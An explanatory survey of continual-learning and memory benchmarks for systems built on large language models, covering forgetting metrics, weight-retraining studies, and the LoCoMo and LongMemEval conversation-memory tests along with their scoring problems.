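# Continual learning and memory benchmarks for systems built on large language models

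## What is being tested and how forgetting is scored

Continual learning is the ability to improve from a sequence of experiences without losing what earlier experience taught. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s, and more recently in systems built on large language models, such as chat assistants and coding agents. A large language model is a neural network, trained on a great deal of text, that reads a passage and writes a continuation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks for continual learning and memory test whether a system keeps what people have told it, drops what is no longer true, and gets better at its work through experience.

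Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed after release. The model therefore begins each session with no record of the last. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, asks about dinner in a later session, and gets a suggestion of chicken. In longer work, the wasted effort adds up. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday morning and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

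### Where a system can keep its experience

There are three places to put experience: the weights, the context window and an external store.

Further training can write experience into the weights, so that the model can use it without being given it again in the prompt, but this method is slow and imprecise. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, point out that retraining after every session costs too much, and that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. Developers also can't easily find and remove a single fact from the weights afterwards.

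The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once. Whatever a developer or user puts there takes effect immediately but lasts only for the session. Models also use a long context less reliably than a short one, so a model may overlook a user's remark that they are vegetarian if hours of talk about programming follow it.

An external store is a set of files or a database outside the model. Software copies text from it into the context window when the text seems relevant. The store survives between sessions, and a developer can inspect or delete a single record. The taxonomy in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds a fourth place to store information, the model's saved internal activations, which are hard to inspect and which other models can't use.

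The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, put all of this into one formula. At step $n$ a learner has weights $\theta_n$ and a stored state $s_n$. It meets some experience $e_n$, and an update rule $U_n$ produces the next weights and the next state:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Classical continual learning mostly changes the weights $\theta$. If the weights are frozen, everything the system learns has to be stored in $s$. For a language-model agent, $s$ is part of the harness, which is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: prompts, memory, skill files, tools and control code.

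A memory system is the part of the harness that handles text from past interactions. It extracts what is worth keeping, stores it, retrieves it when it matters, and updates it when something changes. *MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for building such systems, has separate modules for extraction, updating and retrieval.

Mem0 is an example of this cycle. When a new pair of messages arrives, a language model reads it along with a running summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, then writes candidate facts. For each fact, the software finds the ten stored memories closest in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The language model then picks one of four operations: add the fact, use it to extend an existing memory, delete a memory it contradicts, or do nothing. If the vegetarian later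 reports eating fish, this step should delete the old record.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores notes instead of bare facts. Each note holds the original text, its time, links to related notes, and keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. When a new note is added, the system can rewrite the descriptions, keywords and tags of its nearest neighbours, so an older note can change even when nobody has said anything new about its subject. *Memory OS of AI Agent* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents MemoryOS, which borrows from computer operating systems. It holds the seven latest exchanges in a queue and moves older ones into segments grouped by topic. Each segment has a "heat" score that is higher the more often the system has retrieved it, the more exchanges it contains and the more recently the system used it. The system uses hot segments to update a long-term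 profile of the user, and deletes the coldest ones when the segment store fills up. It draws on the queue, the segments and the profile to answer questions.

Mem0 deletes a record when newer information contradicts it. MemoryOS removes segments with low heat scores, and the score doesn't depend on whether a segment is true, so an outdated segment that keeps coming up retains a high score. A benchmark full of changing facts will therefore test different parts of these designs than a benchmark with a very long history.

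Systems also differ in the kind of knowledge they hold. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between declarative and procedural memory from psychology. Declarative memory holds facts and events, such as the location of a file. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do a task, such as running the tests before committing a change, or the lesson that a certain kind of answer displeases users. Researchers agree less on how to divide declarative memory further. *MemoryBench* uses "episodic" for anything that depends on a particular user, including a personal profile, and "semantic" for general knowledge. Du uses "episodic" for records of single events and "semantic" for what a system abstracts from them, so three corrections of a date format become the semantic record that this user writes the day first. *MemoryBench* would call that same record episodic,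 so a score for "semantic memory" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### Four claims a benchmark may test

Du's debugging assistant is a convenient case for separating the claims that people make when they say a system "remembers" or "learns".

- **Recall.** The assistant can report which fix crashed the build on Friday.
- **Revision of outdated facts.** After the team moves its test files, the assistant gives the new location and stops acting on the old one.
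- **Improvement on recurring tasks.** It repairs bugs in this codebase more often, or more quickly, than it did in its first week.
- **Improvement on new tasks.** It also does better in a codebase that it has never seen.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Good search over a complete record is enough for much of recall. Revision is harder because the old and new statements resemble each other, so the same search returns both. The system then has to work out which one still holds, sometimes when nobody has explicitly announced the change.

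Another problem is that recurring tasks can raise a score even when the system has learned nothing it could apply elsewhere. If the same bug returns, for example, an assistant can fix it by copying last week's answer. Reusing answers may be all a user wants, but a benchmark that tests for more needs held-out tasks, which never appear in the sequence from which the system gathers its experience. It also needs a baseline, since a strong model may do well on later tasks with no memory at all. The natural baseline is a stateless run, in which the same system does the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. The gain is the score with memory kept minus the stateless score.

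The CLE Team object on these grounds to how many memory benchmarks work. LoCoMo consists of long conversations with questions about them, and a system can answer every question without showing that what it retained improves its later work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four conditions for memory to improve later work: the record survives in the store, it reaches the model when needed, the model uses it, and the use helps. A recall question checks the first two and, if the answer is right, a simple form of the third. It doesn't test whether the assistant, having retrieved the note about Friday's crash, would avoid trying the same fix on Monday.

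### From catastrophic interference to the accuracy matrix

These benchmarks take their measures from older research on forgetting in networks that store what they learn in their weights. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one, then trained it on further material. According to French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network lost the earlier sums abruptly, whereas people forget gradually. Ratcliff found the same in various types of networks. All the tasks share one set of weights, so adjusting the weights for a new task disrupts what the network learned for earlier ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 review, still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn incrementally.

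For a long time, most papers on learning a sequence of tasks reported only the average performance across all of them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task in the sequence each time it finishes learning one. The results form a square accuracy matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has learned task $i$. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over the sequence. Entries on the diagonal give the accuracy on each task just after the model has learned it, entries below the diagonal give the accuracy on that task after the model has learned later ones, and entries above the diagonal give the accuracy on tasks it has not yet learned.

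With $T$ tasks in the sequence, final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Backward transfer is the net effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the last row with the diagonal and leaves out the final task, which has nothing after it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative value means that later learning lowered performance on earlier tasks on average. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, computed from the entries just above the diagonal, as how much earlier learning helps on a task before the model has trained on it.

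Their own experiments show why average accuracy alone is not enough. One uses twenty tasks of reading handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each. Twenty small networks, one for each task, ended with an average accuracy of 0.56, and a single shared network, trained with a penalty meant to protect old skills, ended at 0.55. But backward transfer was zero for the separate networks, because training on one task could not affect the others, and -0.19 for the shared network, which had learned a good deal more and then lost it.

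Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, found a gap in backward transfer. It takes the score right after training on a task as the reference point, although a later task may first raise that score and another may then ruin it. They define forgetting instead as the loss from the best score the model had reached before the latest round of training:

$$f_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}$$

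They illustrate it with a task whose accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.8, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, and their measure gives a loss of 0.3.

A system whose weights never change can still forget. A record may remain in the store but rank so low in the search results that the model never receives it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Or the software may rewrite a shared page of instructions for new tasks and lose advice that helped with earlier ones. The accuracy matrix therefore still applies, with states of the memory in place of states of the network. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts backward transfer and forgetting in this way, as part of a larger set of measures. It includes the current score when finding the best score, so its measure of forgetting can never be negative.

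Chen and colleagues use two related terms, plasticity and stability, for agents that carry their memory through a stream, an ordered sequence of tasks. Their streams are divided into blocks, each containing one kind of task. Plasticity is how much the system improves on the tasks it is working on. They calculate it as the score at the end of a task's own block minus the score with the unmodified starting harness, averaged over the kinds of task. Stability is how well performance on the other tasks survives that improvement. It combines two losses: how far a task falls below its starting score before its own block begins, and how far it falls after its block ends. Only positive losses count, and the stability score is the negative of their total, so a perfect score is zero.

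### A worked example

Suppose a system meets three tasks in turn, and a tester fills in the matrix as it goes.

| Just after training on | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80 | | |
| Task B | 90 | 75 | |
| Task C | 70 | 78 | 70 |

Final average accuracy is (70 + 78 + 70) / 3 = 72.7. The other measures depend on the reference point each one uses and on whether gains can offset losses.

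| Measure | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | -10 | +3 | left out | -3.5 |
| Loss from best earlier score, Chaudhry and colleagues | 20 | -3 | left out | 8.5 |
| The same, never below zero, as in Dong and colleagues | 20 | 0 | left out | 10 |
| Loss since the end of the task's own block, Chen and colleagues | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

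The figure of 72.7 would be the same for a system that scored 70 on A and 78 on B from the start and never lost a point. Backward transfer shows only a small loss, because B's three-point gain offsets part of A's decline and the calculation leaves out A's peak of 90. Average forgetting, the 10 in the third row, measures A's decline from that peak, but it leaves out B's improvement and penalizes the system for A's earlier gain. If A had stayed at 80 after training on B and the final scores were the same, average forgetting would be 5.

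If the system scores 60 on every task before learning any of them, its plasticity is (20 + 15 + 10) / 3 = 15. Its stability is -3.3, as long as neither B nor C drops below 60 before the system learns it. B's later three-point gain counts towards neither measure. Either number alone is not very informative, because a system that writes nothing to its memory has a perfect stability of zero but also a plasticity of zero. Chaudhry and colleagues describe this trade-off in neural networks, where strongly protecting old tasks reduces forgetting but makes the model slow to learn new ones.

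A metric's name does not reliably identify how it was calculated. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test of continual learning on photographs, uses "backward transfer" to mean the average of the entries below the diagonal, with no subtraction. On the matrix above, that gives 79.3, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives -3.5.

Chance also affects the measures unequally. Suppose an unchanging system answers a question correctly half the time. Over four tests, it has a 15 in 16 chance of answering correctly at least once, but only a 1 in 2 chance of answering correctly on the last test. Subtracting the last result from the best therefore gives about 44 points of forgetting on average, even though none has occurred. The risk is greatest when a benchmark marks single questions right or wrong and the model's answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues reduce the error by averaging eight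 attempts at each question, but any measure that counts losses and ignores gains will keep some of it. Backward transfer avoids this bias because lucky and unlucky results cancel out over enough questions.

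## Tests of models whose weights are retrained

When a system learns by changing its weights, a tester can measure forgetting by training it on one dataset after another and retesting it on the earlier ones. Each round of training and testing fills in one row of the accuracy matrix. A shorter test has only one round of training. The tester scores the model on benchmarks unrelated to the new task, fine-tunes it for that task (trains it further on a smaller dataset), and runs the same benchmarks again. This shows what happens to abilities the model already had, while training on a sequence of datasets also shows whether the model keeps what it learned from fine-tuning.

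In 2022 Jang and colleagues proposed a test called continual knowledge learning. They trained language models further on recent news, then asked about three groups of facts: unchanged facts, facts that the news had made out of date, and new facts. Their summary measure divides the drop in score on unchanged facts by the gain on the other two groups, so a value of 1 means the model forgets one old fact for each one it learns. TRACE, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, also tests skills. It trains a model on eight datasets in a row, including specialist subjects, other languages, code and mathematics, and then retests its general abilities. After this training, the accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.8% to 2%.

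No single suite has replaced them. Each of the recent papers discussed here uses its own tests, mostly to compare training methods that might reduce forgetting.

### Changing fewer weights

If forgetting comes from tasks sharing the same weights, one remedy is to change fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of a million slots replaces part of one layer. Each slot holds trainable numbers, and the model reads only a few slots for each word or piece of a word. The authors call this table a memory, but it is part of the weights and holds no text.

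Their method trains only the slots that matter for the new material. It gives each slot $i$ a score:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ while processing the new text, $B$ is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. The score is high for a slot that the model reads often for the new text but seldom otherwise, and near zero for one that it needs for every sentence, perhaps for grammar. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

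Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using paraphrases of a single fact in each training step. They then retested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, and measured word overlap with the correct answers (F1). The F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% after LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. It fell by 11% after sparse updates.

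Those percentages are relative to a low starting score. Baseline models whose weights barely changed score about 0.14 out of 1, so a fall of 89% is a loss of about 0.12. The three methods also used different optimizers (the procedures that turn errors into weight changes), each chosen because it worked best for that method. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimizer.

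The choice of slots matters as well as their number. The model forgot more when slots were ranked by how often it read them, without the correction for ordinary text, and the difference grew when only 50 slots were trained. A fact typically occupies 100 to 500 slots, counted as those the model reads both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. Some facts need fewer, and updating 25 slots was enough for the model to learn that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was named Vienna.

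The method needs a model with such a table, and few models have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the tables to models after pretraining and again finds little forgetting, while full fine-tuning resulted in little learning and badly damaged performance on GSM8K. Both papers mainly test the learning of facts, so it is unclear whether a skill such as debugging would fit into so few slots.

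### Training on the model's own answers

Another approach lets all the weights change and alters the training data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call data on-policy when the current version of the model generates it.

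Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or reaching a given number by arithmetic. They then retested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger Llama model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question from the model and compares their scores.

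| Model and target task | Supervised: gain on target | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on target | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | -0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | -0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
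| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | -0.3 |

*Drops are averages over the tasks outside the target, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.*

Supervised training improved instruction following more, but on Llama the losses on other tasks were larger than the gain. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found the same pattern on three language tasks and one simulated robot task. It trained dozens of models with different settings so that the result would not depend on any single choice.

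The theory makes this outcome look surprising at first. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal distribution over answers and $\pi$ the model's own. Supervised training minimizes the first of these two divergences, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model in effect minimizes the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

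The first is large wherever the model gives little probability to a good answer, so training pushes the model to cover every kind of good answer. The second counts only answers the model gives, so the model can settle on one kind of good answer and abandon the rest. By that reasoning, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues checked this with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and one the new task. When the model was a single curve, the usual reasoning held. Gaining 0.9 of overlap with the new task meant losing 0.64 of overlap with the old knowledge under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. When the model had two curves, with one already on the old knowledge, the loss was 0.12 under the supervised objective. The reinforcement objective left the old curve almost intact because only the other curve had to move.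 The explanation therefore depends on a large model having room to learn the new behaviour without disturbing the old, which is plausible but is assumed in the toy example.

Their experiments on real models more firmly support the role of on-policy data. Removing the penalty for straying from the starting model made little difference, except for instruction-tuned Llama models. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers, learned less but also forgot little. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused heavy forgetting, but the forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This approach also took less computation than full reinforcement learning.

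Reinforcement learning needs a rule that can score any answer, but developers often have only worked examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use such examples to get on-policy data by giving one model two roles. The student answers a question, and the teacher is the same model with an expert's answer to that question in its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each successive word towards the teacher's. The teacher was more accurate on a set of tool-use problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model they used picked the right call every time with the expert's answer and 42% of the time without it.

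They then trained a single model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next, whereas self-distillation preserved the earlier skills. The published curves are scaled from the untrained model's score to the best score either method reached, so they show retention clearly but not how much the model learned in absolute terms.

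A second experiment tested new facts, from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Unusually for this literature, it included a retrieval baseline.

| Method | Answers with every detail correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles themselves | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
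| Retrieval, always given the right article | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming any disaster. Supervised fine-tuning trailed self-distillation by 9 points on the direct questions and by 18 on the indirect ones. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning taught the model to repeat particular answers more than to use the facts. Retrieval scored highest, at 91%, but its search step never failed, so that score is an upper bound for the baseline.

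Training with self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also report that the model still loses some of its earlier abilities.

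### Reinforcement learning over five tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute that reinforcement learning inherently resists forgetting. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical images, finding the shortest route in a picture, mathematics (largely geometry), jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the model did poorly before this training, because older datasets may have been in the pretraining data, which could make those tasks easier to retain. These are the results for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model.

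| Just after training on | Medical | Navigation | Mathematics | Puzzles | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 71.0 | | | | |
| Navigation | 65.2 | 46.1 | | | |
| Mathematics | 64.7 | 11.0 | 61.4 | | |
| Puzzles | 63.2 | 11.0 | 60.2 | 74.5 | |
| Charts | 60.6 | 15.3 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 43.7 |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting here, though again less than supervised fine-tuning did. The navigation score fell 35 points after training on one more task and ended below 20.8, the model's score before any reinforcement learning. Backward transfer, by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, comes to -13.6 points for reinforcement learning and -28.1 for supervised fine-tuning on the same sequence of tasks. The final average was also higher with reinforcement learning, at 48.5 compared with 40.3.

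Navigation accounts for more than half of that loss, and its scoring makes any decline look steep because an answer counts only if every move is right. On a ten-move route, if moves were independent, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% per move would reduce the share of routes the model gets right from about 60% to 11%. The other three earlier tasks lost between 5 and 10 points each, which is more typical.

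In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) sum up this literature by saying that models trained with reinforcement learning reportedly forget less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but still forget severely over a sequence of tasks. The number of tasks may well matter. Chen, Razin and colleagues saw almost no loss in other abilities after one task, while Luo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had dropped after five tasks from 59.5 to 53.1 on average across eleven outside benchmarks.

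But the number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because navigation performance collapsed after only one more task, while self-distillation held up over three. The papers also test different things after training. *Retaining by Doing* retests abilities from the model's original training, which may be more durable than a skill learned a few hundred steps earlier. The models, the type of data and the familiarity of the tasks differ too, and none of these papers varies the number of tasks while holding the rest fixed. The results conflict only if one takes the earlier ones to show that reinforcement learning causes no forgetting at all.

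Luo and colleagues offer a reason why the protection might run out. They prove a limit on how far performance on an old task can change:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2} D}$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer, and $D$ is the average divergence between the old and new models at each step of an answer, measured on the old task's questions. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning limits divergence on the new task's questions, which helps only if the two tasks' questions are alike. In the paper's tests, adding that penalty raised the final average from 48.5 to 52.2 on the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 44.3 to 42.3 on a smaller one. Data from the model's own answers would seem to have the same weakness, since the model is also answering the new task's questions.

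Their remedy protects a small set of weights, rather than training only a small set, as sparse updating does. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most, 2.5% of them in this model, and penalizes later changes to them. The final average was 67.3, compared with 55.9 for the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline and 56.2 when the same number of weights were chosen at random for protection.

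### Free labels, known boundaries and no notes

All of these experiments give the model good training signals that it does not have to find for itself. Shenfeld and colleagues need an expert's answer to each question, *Retaining by Doing* requires a rule that marks answers right or wrong, and Lin and colleagues need paraphrases of facts already known to be true. A coding assistant at work might receive only a report that a build failed, perhaps days later. Someone has to find the cause and turn it into a training example before any of these methods can use it.

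The tester also knows where each task starts and stops, as the accuracy matrix requires. Some methods need this information too. The method from Luo and colleagues needs a signal that a task has ended before it can mark the weights to protect. Sparse memory finetuning doesn't, because it chooses its slots separately for each batch. Its experiments still follow a planned stream of one kind of material, whereas an assistant's work may move between codebases several times a day, or change so gradually that there is no boundary between tasks.

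Few of these tests compare retrained models with systems that keep notes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural current solution for factual learning, but they didn't include it in their experiments. They argue that weights should matter more for reasoning and coding, where it is hard to know what to look up, but they don't test that claim. The retrieval baseline for the 2025 disasters covers only facts. Lenton and colleagues observe that papers on memory-based agents often cite the cost or forgetting of fine-tuning as motivation but seldom compare their agents against it. Their benchmark is one of the few that test both trained weights and stored notes on the same stream.

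## Questions about long conversations in LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Testing a system that keeps its experience as text requires no training. The tester gives it a long conversation and then asks questions about what people said. Papers on memory systems mostly report results on two such tests, both from 2024. LoCoMo uses conversations between pairs of fictional friends, and LongMemEval uses one person's chats with an assistant. Both tests mainly measure recall, although LongMemEval also includes some questions about facts that changed.

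### LoCoMo's invented friendships

In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated LoCoMo's conversations with language models and had people correct them. GPT-3.5 writes both sides of each conversation. It first expands a few sentences about each speaker into a persona that describes their job, habits and relationships. A second model then writes up to 25 events in that speaker's life over six to twelve months and records which events caused which, producing what the paper calls a temporal event graph. In one example, Jack wants to manage a hotel, so he enrols in a hotel management course in July and posts happily about it three months later.

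The speakers talk in dated sessions. For each session, the model receives the speaker's persona, a summary of earlier sessions, relevant notes and what has happened to the speaker since the last session. Speakers can share images, which are replaced with captions in the question-answering test. Human annotators edited nearly 15% of the turns, partly to remove contradictions, and removed or replaced about 19% of the images.

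Published descriptions of LoCoMo's size disagree because it has had two releases. The first contained 50 conversations, averaging 300 turns and 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Maharana explained in the GitHub thread *Evaluation Benchmark Details* (praeclarumjj3, 2024) that the team had kept only the longest conversations for the benchmark. The second release has ten, averaging 588 turns, 27 sessions and 16,618 tokens. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) still describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns. Chhikara and colleagues count 26,000 tokens per conversation in the set of ten, perhaps because they use a different tokenizer or include names and dates.

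The 1,986 questions fall into five types. The temporal question in the table is from the dataset, and the others are illustrations based on the same conversation, between Caroline and Melanie.

| Type | Number | Question | What the system has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | What cause did Melanie's charity race support? | One remark: mental health |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Which hobbies has Melanie mentioned? | Painting in one session and running in another |
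| Temporal | 321 | When did Melanie run a charity race? | The words "last Saturday" and the date of that session, 25 May 2023 |
| Open-domain | 96 | Which degree would suit Caroline's career plans? | Her interest in counselling, plus outside knowledge of what counsellors study |
| Adversarial | 446 | When did Caroline run her charity race? | Nothing: the race was Melanie's, so the system should say that the conversation gives no answer |

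Each question comes with pointers to the turns that contain the evidence. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the question "What kind of car does Evan drive?" has the answer "Prius" and pointers to turns in sessions 1 and 18. A tester can therefore check separately whether a search found the right turns and whether the model then answered correctly.

Retrieving more of the evidence can improve answers only slightly. Maharana and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the turns that a search ranked highest for each question. Going from 5 turns to 50 raised recall of the evidence from 57% to 83%, but the answer score rose only from 38.8 to 40.5. Short factual notes about each speaker worked better than raw turns, with five notes giving a score of 43.3. Session summaries scored 32.0 at best, even though the search found the right session 85% of the time, probably because the summaries had lost the details.

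### The 446 missing questions

Most papers score 1,540 LoCoMo questions, leaving out the adversarial ones. Chhikara and colleagues say they excluded these because the data contain no correct answers for them. The developers of AutoMem, another memory system, found that their evaluation program had given a score of 100% on these questions because it checked each response for an empty string, which any text contains. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* excludes the adversarial questions because most of the systems it compares don't support them and because spotting an unanswerable question is a different skill from memory. *RecMem* (2026) follows the practice of earlier papers.

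The missing answers are a weak reason to leave these questions out, since the correct response is always to decline. The *LoCoMo* module in the evaluation tool EvalScope scores them with the benchmark's own rule for detecting refusals. Leaving them out also changes the results considerably, as the original paper's scores show. The last column below is the average over the other four question types, weighted by the number of questions.

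| Model | Adversarial only | All 1,986 | Without adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole conversation | 15.7 | 51.6 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, whole conversation | 2.5 | 42.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, last 4,000 tokens | 80.0 | 30.1 | 15.7 |

Llama saw only the end of each conversation, so it lacked the information to answer most questions, and declining is the correct response to this type. Its score of 80.0 is therefore not evidence of good memory. The low scores of the other two models do point to a fault, because those models read the whole conversation and still attributed one speaker's experiences to the other. Most papers use only the 1,540 questions that exclude this type, so they don't penalize a system that always gives an answer.

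### LongMemEval's hidden remarks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, objected that tests such as LoCoMo used conversations between two people, were too short, and didn't cover updated facts or things the assistant had said. Their 500 questions cover five abilities: extracting information, reasoning over several sessions, reasoning about time, updating knowledge, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer.

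LongMemEval builds its questions from 164 attributes of a user, such as belongings and life events. A language model wrote background paragraphs and proposed questions, which human experts filtered and rewrote. The experts then broke each answer into evidence statements, and a model playing the user worked each statement into a chat about something else. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention in passing that they bought a car last month. The researchers scattered these evidence sessions among unrelated chats, some simulated and some from public collections.

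The table shows the seven question types, with the counts that *ContextFact* (2026) gives. The questions are illustrations about one imaginary car owner.

| Type | Number | Question | What the system has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said by the user | 70 | What car did I buy? | A remark made while asking about insurance |
| Said by the assistant | 56 | Which insurer did you suggest first? | The assistant's own earlier reply |
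| Preference | 30 | Can you suggest a weekend drive? | The user's dislike of motorways, which the suggestion has to respect |
| Several sessions | 133 | How much have I spent on the car? | Insurance, tyres and a repair from three sessions, added up |
| Temporal | 133 | How many weeks after buying the car did I have it serviced? | Two dated events and the time between them |
| Knowledge update | 78 | Where do I park? | The street in March and a rented garage in June, of which the later one holds |
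| Abstention | 30 | What colour is my motorbike? | Nothing: the user never mentioned one |

The other six question types already add up to 500, so their counts must include the 30 abstention questions, which are altered versions of ordinary ones.

Each LongMemEval question has its own chat history, in two standard lengths. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. Both use the same questions, so they differ only in how much unrelated chat surrounds the evidence. Wu and colleagues chose filler that would seldom conflict with the evidence. This keeps the correct answers unambiguous, but it makes the evidence easier to find than in a real history, where someone may have talked about three different cars.

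### Word overlap and language-model judges

LoCoMo's original score is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chhikara and colleagues give an example in which the reference answer is "Alice was born in March" and a system answers "Alice is born in July". The two sentences share three of their five words, so the wrong answer gets an F1 score of 0.6. The correct answer "March" scores only 0.33, because its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.2. Maharana and colleagues tried to limit this problem by taking reference answers directly from the conversations where possible and instructing models to copy the original wording.

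Most recent papers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, then decides whether the system's answer is right. For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o with different instructions for each type of question, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Papers on LoCoMo adopted LLM judges later, and the judges have been less reliable there.

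Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are also wrong. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, reports errors in 6.4% of the 1,540 questions, which would limit a perfect system to a score of about 93.6%. In 24 of the faulty questions, the question or answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. In another, Melanie says on Thursday 25 May that she ran a race "last Saturday", but the answer key gives the Sunday before 25 May.

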